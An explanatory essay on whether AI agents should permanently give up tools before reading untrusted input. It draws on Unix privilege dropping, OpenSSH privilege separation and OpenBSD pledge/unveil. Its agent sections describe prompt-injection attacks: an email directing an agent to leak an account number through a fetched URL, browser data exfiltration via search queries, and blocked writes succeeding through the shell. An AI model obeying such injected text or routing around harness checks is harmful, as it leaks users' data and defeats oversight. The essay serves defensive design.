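# Should AI agents irreversibly give up permissions before they read untrusted input?

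## What it means for a program or an AI agent to give up permissions

In computer security, dropping privileges means giving up permissions that a running program no longer needs. Programmers on Unix-like systems have done this for decades, mostly in programs that take input from strangers. A server opens the files and network connections it will need, permanently gives up the rest of its permissions, and only then starts reading input. If an attacker later takes over the server through a bug, the attacker gains fewer permissions.

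AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, have a similar weakness. They read web pages, emails and files that anyone may have written, and instructions hidden in that text can change what they do next. Like the server, an agent could permanently give up its more dangerous tools before it reads any untrusted input. Whether it should depends on how well this approach has worked for ordinary programs and how closely agents resemble them.

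### Processes, the kernel and root

A process is a running program. Each process has its own memory, which the operating system protects from unrelated users. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. A process can do arithmetic on its own memory without the kernel's help, but to open a file, send a packet or start another program, it has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. The kernel checks whether the process has permission, then carries out or refuses the request.

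On Unix, that permission comes mainly from a user ID attached to the process. User ID zero belongs to root, the superuser, who can access everything. The scheme is crude because, as Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) point out in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, the kernel mainly distinguishes root from everyone else. An ordinary user's process can still do harm, such as deleting that user's files or reading that user's mail. A sandbox is a set of limits that leaves a process with fewer permissions than its user ID would normally allow.

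Giving up permissions follows the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from a bug but doesn't make the bug less likely. The protection is also limited, as Provos and colleagues note, because an attacker who takes over a program still gets whatever permissions the program needs to work.

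### Restrict first, then read

What a program needs changes while it runs. A daemon, a program that waits in the background and serves requests, typically needs a lot in its first moments and little afterwards. Many daemons therefore work in phases:

1. The daemon starts as root, with full permissions.
2. It reads its configuration and opens its files and sockets (a socket is an endpoint for network traffic). Some of these only root may open.
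3. It restricts itself for good, for instance by switching to a user ID that owns nothing and making an empty directory the only part of the file system it can see.
4. It starts reading from the network.

This works because a file or socket stays usable once it is open. The daemon can still use the ones it already opened, but it can't open more.

The network tool ping shows why it matters exactly when a program gives up permissions. Ping needs a raw socket, which only root may open, so it used to keep root's powers while it did everything else. *Privilege drop, privilege separation, and restricted-service operating mode in OpenBSD* (2023), by an OpenBSD developer, describes how Theo de Raadt changed this in the 1990s. He moved the opening of the socket to the top of the program and had ping give up root immediately afterwards, before it looked at its command-line options. Ping ran as root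 on behalf of ordinary users, so the options they typed were untrusted input, and ping read them before it received any packet from the network.

Some twenty years later, the developers noticed that when root itself ran ping, the program switched from root to root and gave up nothing. They fixed this by making ping switch to a dedicated user ID. Even when the drop worked, ping's remaining permissions were far too broad. It could still read the private login keys of the person running it and connect to any host on the internet, although it only needs to print text and exchange one kind of packet. OpenBSD later added pledge, a system call that lets a program give up whole categories of operations. Other programs still need root's powers after they start reading input, and their developers can split them into a trusted process and a restricted one, a design called privilege separation.

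### Why the loss has to be permanent

The OpenBSD developer's article describes these measures as a last line of defence against an attacker who is already running their own code inside the process. That code can make any system call the process is still allowed to make, so if one of those calls restores the old permissions, the attacker will use it.

Unix lets a process drop privileges either temporarily or permanently, and the two kinds of drop look alike. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) describes the three user IDs that each process has. The *real* ID identifies the process's owner, the *effective* ID decides most access checks, and the *saved* ID stores an earlier identity for later use. To drop root temporarily, a process removes zero, root's user ID, from its effective ID but keeps it in the saved ID so that it can copy it back later. To drop root permanently, the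 process removes zero from all three IDs, after which it can never get root back.

Programmers make mistakes when they try to give up permissions permanently. For *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (2008), Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner looked for a new example and found one in the first program they examined, the widely used mail server Exim. A comment in Exim's code described one function's change of identity as permanent. This was true on FreeBSD, but on Linux, Solaris and AIX, the same system call changed only the effective ID if the process was not running as root at that moment, leaving the real and saved IDs unchanged. An attacker who took over Exim could then restore its special identity and access all the mail on the system. Tsafrir and colleagues propose a routine that changes every ID, reads the IDs back from the operating system, and stops the program if they differ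 from what the programmer intended.

A temporary drop in permissions protects against the program's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file while running as root, but it does very little against a takeover, which is the concern here. For both programs and agents, a one-way restriction is therefore a loss of permissions that the restricted party cannot undo while it runs. Pledge has this property because later calls can remove more permissions but cannot restore any that were revoked, according to the manual page, OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* (2026).

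### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A language model only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how software turns that text into actions. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, sends it the user's request and a description of the available tools, which might search the web, write a file or send an email. The model returns a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The harness parses this request, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's context (the text it has seen so far) and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is done.

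Pirch and colleagues compare the parts of an agent to an operating system. Tools correspond to system calls, the harness to the kernel, and the model to an untrusted user whose requests the kernel has to check. In practice, harnesses do little checking. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found that 65 of them, mostly protections, had no counterpart in agents. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent.

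People other than the user can influence an agent's output. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email all arrive in the same context, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they had come from the user.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives an example. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and is supposed to show her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which it doesn't need for this task. The email is from an attacker, who instructs the agent to fetch a page on the attacker's server and include the account number in the address. If the agent complies, the attacker receives the number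 in the request.

An agent can leak data without a tool for sending messages, because the address of a page it fetches can carry data out. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the security firm's attacks on several AI-driven browsers, including some that sent data out through search queries. It argues more generally that an attacker can get in through any tool that brings outside content into the context, and get data out through any tool that can make a web request. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had already found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people they work for.

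If the harness had revoked the fetch tool by the time Alice's email came in, it would have refused the injected call, and Alice would still have got her summary. Dongol calls this kind of rule a fence. A fence is more limiting when the task requires a risky tool after the read, such as when Alice wants the agent to answer the email.

### Who chooses, who enforces, and when

"The agent gives up its tools" can describe arrangements that differ in who chooses the restriction, who enforces it, and when it takes effect.

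With pledge, and with seccomp, a Linux facility for filtering a program's own system calls, the developer writes the restriction into the program, so trusted code chooses it and the kernel enforces it. The restriction takes effect where the developer put the call, ideally just before the first untrusted read. Letting the program choose is useful because it can drop the permissions it needed only for startup once startup is over. OpenBSD once had a tool that took its policy from outside the program. According to the OpenBSD developer's article, that policy had to permit everything startup required, and the program then kept those permissions for as long as it ran.

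The developer, the harness or the model may choose which permissions an agent gives up. A developer can fix a list of tools in advance, but must do so without knowing the task. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for code that agents run, notes that an agent's behaviour is generated as it goes and that the safe policy often depends on information that exists only at run time. A harness can instead apply a rule to events as they happen, such as the one Trail of Bits propose for browsers. Under this rule, the agent may make requests freely while its context contains no outside pages. Once the context contains material from one site, the agent may send requests only to that site, and once it contains material from two or more, the agent may send none.

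The model can also choose which permissions to give up. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version in which the model commits to the tools a task requires and the surrounding software disables the others. Attackers target the model, but they have had no chance to influence this choice if the model makes it before reading anything untrusted. The user's request may itself contain untrusted text, though, for instance when the user pastes in text from a malicious website.

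Designers have much less freedom over who enforces the loss of a permission. A prompt can tell the model to stop using a tool, but later text in the context can override that instruction. Li and colleagues apply an old test for security mechanisms, under which a check must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with and simple enough to verify. Rules in the prompt fail all three requirements, and so does a model's decision to give up a tool if the harness would still run it on request. *Lingering Authority* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, treats everything the model outputs as an untrusted request and has a separate component decide what may run.

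Moving the check out of the model is not enough if the agent can bypass it. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the checks were inside individual tools. When the file tool blocked a write to a location, the same write succeeded through the shell, which runs arbitrary commands. Revoking a tool by name therefore achieves little if another tool can produce the same effect.

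Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. If a restriction comes after the read, the model may already be following the attacker's instructions before it takes effect. A daemon's developer can usually point to the line of code where untrusted data first comes in, but an agent may take some in with any tool result. A harder problem is that an agent often finds out what it has to do by reading, whereas a daemon can open everything it needs beforehand.

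The analogy with operating systems is weakest when an attacker takes control. A hijacked process runs the attacker's code, which can read everything in the process's memory, make any system call that remains available, with any arguments, and probe the kernel for bugs. A hijacked model goes on issuing ordinary tool calls, but with bad arguments. Every call still passes through the harness, which can refuse it, but a bad call can look just like a good one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Suppose the harness fixes the plan in advance, so that the assistant can only read the calendar and then send one email to one address. An injection hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the recipient. It can still rewrite the body of the email, and a list of permitted tools cannot prevent that, because the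 task requires sending the email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, draws a similar distinction. It suggests that defenders stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection and think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", something with legitimate authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it. The difference between a hijacked process and a hijacked model shrinks when the agent has a shell, because a single bad argument can then start the attacker's code on the user's machine.

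## OpenSSH: splitting a server into a privileged and an unprivileged process

Ping can drop root early because it needs root only once, to open a socket. Sshd, the OpenSSH server program, needs root repeatedly, to look up passwords, sign messages with the machine's secret key and open a terminal for each user who logs in. OpenSSH is the standard software for encrypted remote login on Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems, and anyone who can reach a machine running sshd over the network can send it data. In the early versions that Provos and colleagues describe, sshd started a new process for every connection and that process ran as root until the user disconnected, so one exploitable bug in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

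Confining sshd from outside doesn't solve this. As Provos and colleagues point out, an external sandbox can't detect whether a user has logged in yet. It has to allow everything that any logged-in user may do, and a stranger who takes over the process before login gets all of those permissions too. Only the program itself tracks what stage a connection has reached. (Similarly, an agent's harness has a record of what the model has read, which a container around the whole agent lacks.) Provos and colleagues' remedy was privilege separation. According to *Examining OpenSSH Sandboxing and Privilege Separation*, an analysis by the software company JFrog, OpenSSH has had it since March 2002. OpenSSH's documentation now describes it as mandatory.

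### The monitor and the child

Provos and colleagues divide the process that serves a connection in two. The monitor keeps root and does very little. The child has almost no permissions and does most of the work, including everything that touches the network. Setting them up takes four steps:

1. When a client connects, sshd forks, which means that it makes a copy of itself. The copy keeps root and becomes the monitor for this one connection.
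2. The monitor opens a socket pair, which is a private two-way channel, and forks again. The new process is the child, and it inherits one end of the channel.
3. The child gives up its permissions for good. It makes an empty directory the root of its file system and then switches to a user ID and a group ID that nothing else uses, in that order, because only root may change the root directory.
4. The child starts reading from the network, and the monitor waits for requests at its end of the channel.

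As in simpler daemons, the child reads untrusted input only after it has been restricted, but here a socket connects it to a process that still has root's permissions. The child can't become root again. It also can't take over another connection's child, because the kernel marks any process that has switched away from root, and only root may then debug it or send it signals.

A hijacked child can still use up processor time and open network connections from the server, which is a problem if other machines trust the server's address. OpenSSH's developers later added a sandbox to restrict the child further. Provos and colleagues assume that the kernel's system calls have no exploitable bugs, since an attacker in the child could use such a bug to escape.

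To split the server, the developers changed only about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines and wrote about 3,000 new ones. A login took 0.775 seconds before the split and 0.777 seconds afterwards, a difference well within the measurement error.

### What the child may ask for, and when

Each request is a short message with a length, a number for the type of request, and some data. The monitor is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states, and its state determines which requests it accepts. When a connection opens, the child may ask once for some numbers it needs to set up encryption, which are in a file it can't open, and once for a signature. Once encryption is running, the child may only ask the monitor to check a user name, and after that it may submit passwords or keys. After a successful login, the allowed requests cover little more than terminals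 and the renewal of encryption keys. If the child makes a request that the current state doesn't allow, the monitor shuts down.

This is stricter than a list of permitted operations, because the monitor also enforces their order and allows some of them only once. An attacker who takes over the child early in a connection has only one or two kinds of request available.

The signature request lets the child use the machine's private key without holding it. At the start of a connection, the server has to prove that it is the machine the user meant to reach. It computes a hash, a short digest of everything the two sides have exchanged, and signs it with the private key. The child conducts the exchange, but the key stays in the monitor, so the child sends the hash to the monitor and gets the signature back.

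A hijacked child could still ask the monitor to sign a hash of the attacker's choosing, but stealing the key would be much worse. With the key, an attacker could pose as the server to anyone, even long after the administrator had fixed the bug. A signature covers only one exchange, and the monitor gives out only one signature before login. The developers are still tightening the limits on this kind of request. A client can also ask the server to prove that it holds its other keys, and since OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) came out in August, the server signs at most once with each key in response.

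Password checks work the same way. The child passes what the user typed to the monitor, which looks up the account and returns yes or no. A hijacked child can't gain access by falsely reporting a successful login, because, as JFrog explains, the monitor must also have approved it.

Sometimes the child needs a resource rather than an answer. Only root can set up a terminal for a user, so the monitor does it and passes the open terminal to the child over the socket. This uses file descriptor passing, a Unix mechanism that lets one process give another an open file. The child can use that terminal but can't open others itself.

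### How permissions grow after login

Once users have logged in, they expect to reach their files. The child process can't give them that access, because it runs under a user ID that owns nothing, and Unix has no portable way for a process without root to switch to another user.

Provos and colleagues get around this by replacing the process. The child sends the connection's state to the monitor, including the encryption keys, the packet counters and any data in its buffers, and then exits. The monitor starts a new process, which switches to the logged-in user's ID, loads the state and continues the connection.

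Under this scheme, a restricted process never regains a permission. A new process gets more permissions than the old one had, but only because the monitor itself has checked a password or key, and those permissions are the user's rather than root's. So sshd can use a one-way restriction and still do things after login that the child could not do before.

The weak point is the state that the old process passes to the new one, since an attacker may have tampered with it. Provos and colleagues have the new process unpack most of it, so that corrupted data can't harm the monitor. An attacker who takes over the new process gets the permissions of a user whose password or key they have just supplied. That user could run any command anyway, unless the server restricts which commands they may run. For servers that do, Provos and colleagues sketch a version with three processes, in which the first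 child keeps handling the encrypted traffic and never hands over its state. This version needs an extra process per login and more copying of data. In July 2026, OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) introduced stricter checks on the state that passes between the processes.

The scheme also depends on file descriptor passing. Provos and colleagues warned in 2003 that without it, privilege separation has to end at login. According to the October 2026 release notes for version 10.6 (OpenSSH, 2026), the process that served a logged-in user had always kept root privileges on a few old systems without it, such as QNX 6 and SCO OpenServer 5. Users could make that process do things their own permissions should have prevented, such as taking over network ports reserved for root. The release turns off two features on those systems, which the developers plan to stop supporting unless someone finds an alternative.

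### How much code still runs as root

Provos and colleagues counted the lines of code on each side of the split, including the libraries that OpenSSH uses. The privileged monitor's side had 8,391 lines, or 32.3 percent, and the unprivileged child's side had 17,589. In OpenSSH's own code, without the libraries, the privileged share was about a quarter. They reason that if bugs were spread evenly, two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker extra permissions.

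They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the assumption behind it is doubtful. Attackers look first at code that parses data from strangers, and most of that code moved into the child, so the benefit could be larger than the line count suggests. On the other hand, nearly half of the privileged lines are cryptographic routines from the OpenSSL library, and the monitor runs some of them on signatures that strangers submit.

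They also analyzed five known bugs in OpenSSH or its libraries, each of which had let an attacker become root, and concluded that the split would have contained them all.

| Bug | When an attacker could use it | What the attacker would have had with the split |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code meant to detect an attack | Before login | The restricted child |
| Memory error in zlib, a compression library | Before login | The restricted child |
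| Error in challenge-response login | Before login | The restricted child |
| Off-by-one error in the code for data channels | After login | The user's own permissions |
| Error in passing on Kerberos login tickets | After login | The user's own permissions |

Although this list was drawn up in hindsight, Provos and colleagues say that some of the bugs were unknown when they built the split. The challenge-response bug is the most persuasive example, because CERT, the security response centre, could already name privilege separation as a solution when it published its warning. The zlib bug is also persuasive, because it was in someone else's code and no audit of OpenSSH's own source would have found it.

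### Bugs on both sides of the split

In 2024, researchers found two closely related bugs, one in the monitor and one in the child. Both are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The first, CVE-2024-6387, involved the time limit that sshd sets for logging in. When the time runs out, a signal interrupts whatever sshd is doing and starts a cleanup routine. That routine called functions that aren't safe to run in the middle of other work, so an interruption at the wrong moment could corrupt memory. Because the privileged process ran this routine, an attacker could run code as root without logging in. Qualys, the security company that found the bug and built a working exploit, says in *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* that it is hard to exploit because an attack takes many attempts. Qualys counted more than 14 million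 potentially vulnerable servers on the internet. Developers had fixed this bug after it first appeared in 2006, then accidentally undid the fix in October 2020. OpenBSD was unaffected only because its developers had built a safer mechanism for this situation in 2001.

A researcher known as Solar Designer found the second bug, CVE-2024-6409, while reviewing Qualys's work. *Re: CVE-2024-6387* (Solar Designer, 2024) describes it as a similar race in the same timeout code, but in the restricted child. OpenSSH's original code was probably safe in practice, but Red Hat's version added audit logging to the cleanup routine, and the logging made unsafe calls. Damien Miller (2024), an OpenSSH developer, replied in the same thread that the bug affected only Red Hat's versions and other users of that patch. An attacker who exploited it would have had the child's reduced permissions instead of root.

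These two bugs are about as close as OpenSSH comes to a controlled experiment, because similar errors in the same part of the program would have had very different consequences. But according to Solar Designer, nobody had tried to exploit the second bug, so its smaller impact is inferred from the design of the split and hasn't been demonstrated with an attack.

CVE-2023-25136 adds a little more evidence. It was a double free, a bug in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice and can corrupt it. When JFrog's researchers triggered the bug, the sandbox killed the process for making a forbidden system call. JFrog concludes that the split and the sandbox together keep attackers from turning such a bug into privileged access. That is plausible, but the test only shows the sandbox ending a process that had already gone wrong. An attacker running code in the child would try to use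 only permitted calls.

After the 2024 bugs, OpenSSH's developers continued to separate the privileged and unprivileged processes. A forked child begins as a copy of its parent, so it starts with the parent's code and memory layout even though it has lost the permissions. *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?* (Miller, 2024) describes a plan to turn the remaining parts into separate programs that share little code and inherit no memory. OpenSSH's *release 10.0* carried out one step in April 2025 by moving the login code into its own program.

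### When the privileged side makes the wrong decision

Privilege separation assumes that an attacker has to take over the unprivileged child process and then can't get any further, but some attackers don't need to take over anything.

In November 2026, Alpine Linux's *Security advisory* (2026) warned that attackers could log in to some of its systems without knowing any password. In certain configurations, sshd's password check could report a match where there was none. The attack needed one connection and worked every time. In Provos and colleagues' design, the monitor makes this check, and after a false match it starts a process with the user's permissions, just as it would after a real one. On some of Alpine's official cloud images, an attacker could then gain root access. OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) place the root cause outside sshd. The flaw was in how a C library reported an error,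 but the monitor relied on that library.

Another bug from 2026 also affected the rules about who may log in: according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in OpenSSH*, versions before 10.3 mishandled part of the rules for authorised keys, and someone with a valid login could get root. The monitor is again the process that decides whether a key is acceptable.

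OpenSMTPD, the OpenBSD project's mail server, had a worse vulnerability, even though its developers had split it into several processes with different permissions. CVE-2020-7247, which researchers disclosed in January 2020, was a mistake in the code that checks a sender's address, and it let some malformed addresses through. OpenSMTPD later put the address into a command it ran to deliver the mail, and in the affected default setup that command ran as root. An attacker could therefore run commands as root by sending an email.

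The network-facing process read the email and passed on an address, as it was designed to, and the privileged process acted on that address. The attacker didn't need to hijack the network-facing process, so removing more of its permissions would not have stopped the attack. An agent's harness has the same problem if it runs a privileged command containing text from an untrusted email, even if the model that read the email has no tools.

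### Flaws in the interface between the parts

An attacker who controls the child process can send the monitor anything, so the channel between them is also a target. Provos and colleagues recommend auditing it carefully. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) measured how often such interfaces are vulnerable.

ConfFuzz is a tool that takes a program and picks a boundary inside it, for instance between an image editor and the library that reads its image files. It treats one side as hijacked, alters the data that side sends across, and records crashes on the other side. In tests on 39 such arrangements, covering 25 popular programs, it produced 15,371 crashes, which came from 629 distinct flaws. Only 3 of the arrangements had no flaws. In more than three quarters of the arrangements, the hijacked side could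 make the other side write to memory it shouldn't.

We can't tell from these figures how many flaws OpenSSH has, because Lefeuvre and colleagues didn't test it. Most of their splits were hypothetical and divided programs whose developers had never expected one part to attack another, although 16 of the 39 splits had appeared in earlier research as examples of what to isolate. They also examined one split that people rely on, between the privileged master process and the workers of the web server Nginx, and found a flaw about ten years old that let a hijacked worker corrupt the master's memory. It was hard to do much with the flaw, because the worker could change only bytes that already had a particular value.

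The study found no correlation between the number of functions in an interface and the number of flaws. The interface between the Apache web server and one of its modules had a single function and 71 flaws, because that function passes a structure with more than 75 fields, most of them pointers to other parts of the server's memory. In every arrangement without flaws, the interface passed data only to the hijacked side. The number of tools an agent has left is likewise a poor measure of safety, because a shell is a single tool that can run many different programs.

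Isolating a secret doesn't protect it either if the interface is poorly designed. Lefeuvre and colleagues tested two ways of isolating encryption keys in the OpenSSL library, and in each case a single flaw let them extract the keys. In the narrower of the two, the isolated code let its caller choose which memory to treat as the key and which as the data. They conclude that the isolated part has to keep its own record of where the valid keys are. OpenSSH's signature request is much narrower, since the child sends a hash and gets back a signature.

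In their 2003 design, Provos and colleagues let the child allocate memory in a region that the monitor could also access, because the compression library's state was too complex to pack into a message. Lefeuvre and colleagues single out memory management across a boundary as a pattern to avoid, and it had already caused trouble in OpenSSH. Some compilers could remove a safety check from the shared allocator, which exposed the monitor to a hijacked child, and in 2016 version 7.4 dropped support for compression before login.

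### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote the mail server qmail, calls work on reducing permissions a distraction in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007). He argues that taking permissions away may limit the damage from some bugs but almost never fixes them. He also says it isn't the same as reducing the amount of trusted code, by which he means code that could violate the user's security requirements if it misbehaved. He wants programmers to make fewer mistakes, write less code, and put as much of it as possible where its bugs can do no harm.

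Provos and colleagues had nearly the same goal four years earlier. They wrote that privilege separation was meant to reduce the amount of code that runs with special privilege, which is what their line count measures. Bernstein's definition is stricter because code can harm a user without having root.

Before login, OpenSSH's unprivileged child process nearly meets Bernstein's standard for untrusted code. Each connection has its own child, so an attacker who hijacks one through their own connection gets no access to another user's session. Ideally, as Provos and colleagues put it, attackers can only deny service to themselves. Ping falls far short of the standard. Even after it dropped root, it could read its user's private login keys, so Bernstein is right that the user still had to trust every line of it. An agent that loses its tools before it reads an email falls somewhere between the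 two. The attacker can't make Alice's agent send her account number to a stranger, but can still make it give her a false summary, so the model remains trusted code in Bernstein's sense.

His preferred remedy, removing the bugs, has recently become faster. According to the release notes for OpenSSH 10.5, many of the security reports the team receives now come from AI models or people using them. That version checks the type of a login key before parsing it, as a researcher at Anthropic suggested, so people who haven't logged in can reach less of the parsing code.

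Attackers can use the same tools. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Miller reports that AI agents have rediscovered bugs quickly, "sometimes within hours", and that the team now considers it dangerous to keep a bug secret for long before fixing it. An administrator who takes a day to install an update may therefore be running a server that attackers already know how to break into. This makes containment more useful, as long as the bug is in the unprivileged child process.

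## OpenBSD's pledge and unveil: how they work and who uses them

A split like OpenSSH's needs root, so a program that an ordinary user starts can't protect itself this way. OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system whose developers prioritize security, has two system calls that let any program restrict itself, often in two or three lines of code. Pledge limits the kinds of operations the program can perform, and unveil limits which files it can access.

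Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's founder, proposed pledge in July 2015. *Pledge*, part of isopenbsdsecu.re's independent review of OpenBSD's defences, describes it as a response to seccomp. Developers who use seccomp usually write small filter programs that the kernel runs on each system call, and de Raadt thought it insane to write a program to watch your own program.

### Pledge: a list that can only get shorter

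OpenBSD's manual page for pledge sorts what a program can ask of the kernel into about three dozen groups and gives each a short name, called a promise. These are some of them:

| Promise | What the program may still do |
|---|---|
| stdio | Manage its memory, and read and write files and connections that are already open |
| rpath | Open files for reading |
| wpath | Open files for writing |
| cpath | Create and remove files |
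| inet | Make and accept internet connections |
| dns | Look up the addresses of servers by name |
| proc | Fork, and send signals to other processes |
| exec | Start other programs |
| settime | Set the clock |

A program calls pledge with a list of the promises (named groups of system calls) it still needs, and the kernel immediately blocks the rest. The program can call pledge again to shorten the list, but a call that tries to add a promise fails. If the program attempts something outside its list, the kernel usually kills it with a signal it can't intercept. A program that passes an empty list can only exit or compute on memory it shares with another process.

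A process limited to the stdio promise can still use files and connections it has already opened, so its developer also has to close any it shouldn't keep.

Calling pledge more than once is useful when a program's job depends on what the user asks for. *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD*, Beck's 2018 slides, gives the example of nc, a general-purpose tool for network connections. Nc starts with a broad list of promises and then drops some depending on the operation the user chose, usually ending with only stdio and inet. An agent could likewise use the user's request to narrow its tools before it reads anything else.

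Killing programs that violate their pledge has exposed bugs. flak's *going full pledge*, a 2015 post by an OpenBSD developer, describes one in iked, a daemon that sets up encrypted tunnels. Its restricted process tried to look up protocol names in a file it couldn't open, failed quietly and printed numbers instead. Once iked used pledge, the same attempt crashed it, so the developers noticed the mistake and moved the code into another process.

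A crash also stops an attacker from trying something else. If a harness only refuses a tool call, a hijacked model can try other tools, such as the shell, which Li and colleagues used to get around a blocked write.

### Unveil: hiding the rest of the file system

Pledge doesn't distinguish between a user's files, so a program with the rpath promise can open any file its user may read, including private login keys. Beck reports that ping, which doesn't need such files, now pledges only stdio, inet and dns and can no longer open them.

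A web browser does need files. Beck points out that Chrome had already pledged, but that a hijacked browser "could still go after my ssh keys". He and de Raadt designed unveil to close this gap, and it first appeared in OpenBSD 6.4. The manual page, OpenBSD's *unveil*, describes how a program uses it:

1. The first call names a path and what the program may do there: read, write, execute, or create and remove. Every other part of the file system disappears from the program's view.
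2. Further calls make more paths visible. A rule for a directory covers everything below it, unless a more specific rule applies.
3. The program locks the list, either with a final call that has two empty arguments or by calling pledge without the promise named "unveil". After that it can't add any paths.

Pledge starts with all permissions and only removes them, but until a program locks unveil, each new unveil call can reveal another part of the file system. Code that hijacked the program before then could make the login keys visible again. The manual strongly recommends locking unveil, and the program has to do so before its first untrusted read.

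In 2020, SerenityOS became the second operating system to adopt both calls. Its manual page viewer, for example, unveils the directory containing the pages as read-only, then locks the list of unveiled paths.

A program that tries to access a file hidden by unveil gets an ordinary error, usually that the file doesn't exist, and keeps running. OpenBSD's manual warns that programs misbehave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear. It describes unveil as a tool for a developer who knows the program well and calls hiding files from arbitrary programs dangerous.

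### What happens when a restricted program starts another

When a process executes a new program, that program normally starts without pledge restrictions and always starts without unveil restrictions, so it can see the whole file system again. A hijacked program that kept the exec promise can therefore escape much of its confinement by starting a shell, if it has access to one.

A developer can limit this in two ways. Pledge takes a second list of promises, which applies to any program the process executes later. Unveil can limit the process to executing only a few programs. The second list restricts operations but not files, and Beck said in 2018 that it wasn't easy to use and needed to be combined with unveil.

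*Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) describes gmid, a small server that delivers files and runs scripts on request. Its developer split it into a process that listens to the network and a process that starts the scripts. Under seccomp, and under Capsicum, FreeBSD's equivalent, a script inherits the restrictions of the process that started it and might not work, so the second process had to stay unrestricted. Under pledge and unveil, a script starts without those restrictions, so the developer could restrict both processes.

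Alhindi and Hallett attribute this to child processes not inheriting the sandbox, but that explanation is too broad. According to the manual, restrictions stop applying when a process executes a new program, and the developer can partly prevent this by setting the second list. This behavior helps gmid, but it also means the scripts run unrestricted unless they call pledge too. An agent would have the same gap if it gave up its dangerous tools but could still start a second agent that had them.

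### The time daemon's three processes

OpenBSD's ntpd keeps the computer's clock correct by getting the time from internet servers. It has to look up the servers' addresses, exchange data with these untrusted machines and set the clock, which is a privileged operation. Its developers had split it into three processes, and Beck lists the pledge promises for each.

The process that talks to the time servers promises stdio and inet, so it can exchange packets but can't open files or set the clock. A second process promises stdio and dns and only looks up addresses. The master process has settime, which lets it set the clock, but no process that exchanges data with the internet can do so directly.

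The process that talks to the servers also makes an encrypted web connection, which ntpd uses to check that the times it receives are plausible. To verify the web server's identity, the process needs certificates stored in a file. It can't open that file after it has pledged, so ntpd loads the certificates into memory beforehand.

If a malicious time server sends a reply that exploits a bug in this process, the attacker can make network connections from the machine but can't read the user's files or start a shell. The attacker can also make the process report a false time. No set of promises can prevent this, because the process has to be able to report the time. As with the OpenSMTPD bug, the privileged process has to check what it receives.

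### Two studies of who uses them

Alhindi and Hallett studied how much open-source software restricts itself. Between April and August 2023, they downloaded the source code of nearly every package for four operating systems and searched it for calls to pledge, unveil, seccomp, Capsicum and Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism for restricting access to files. They excluded calls that appeared only in comments or tests and checked the remaining matches by hand. They also counted packages that don't restrict themselves but depend on one that does, and looked at which processes were running after a clean installation booted.

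| System | Packages that restrict themselves | Packages that depend on one that does | Restricted processes after startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | 406 of 59,893 (0.68%) | 17.0% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 396 of 63,706 (0.62%) | 37.3% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 114 of 7,700 (1.48%) | 24.7% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 43 of 30,763 (0.14%) | 45.2% | 3 of 47 |

Alhindi and Hallett's abstract gives the result as less than 1 percent of packages, which is true of the total and of three systems but not of OpenBSD. The percentages are also rough. Counting packages rather than programs raises Debian's, because 97 of its 406 packages are versions of Firefox, most presumably for different languages. The totals also include packages that contain only documentation and have nothing to restrict, which lowers the percentages.

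The figures for dependence are a poor measure of protection. Vagrant, a tool for managing virtual machines, counts as depending on a restricted package because it needs the OpenSSH client. The client's restrictions apply only to the client, so a bug in Vagrant's own code would still let an attacker do everything Vagrant can do.

Alhindi and Hallett's largest omission is the core software of OpenBSD and FreeBSD, such as the shell and the standard daemons, which ships as part of the operating system rather than as packages. This matters because 92 percent of the running processes on a fresh OpenBSD machine had restricted themselves (last column of the table).

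In *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils*, Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari (2026) tracked the use of both calls within OpenBSD itself across 19 releases and found steady, roughly linear growth. Programs in the directories that hold most of the system's commands and daemons were especially likely to have changed. Larger programs didn't consistently make more calls than smaller ones. Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that adopting such restrictions is "not necessarily as troublesome" as researchers have often suggested.

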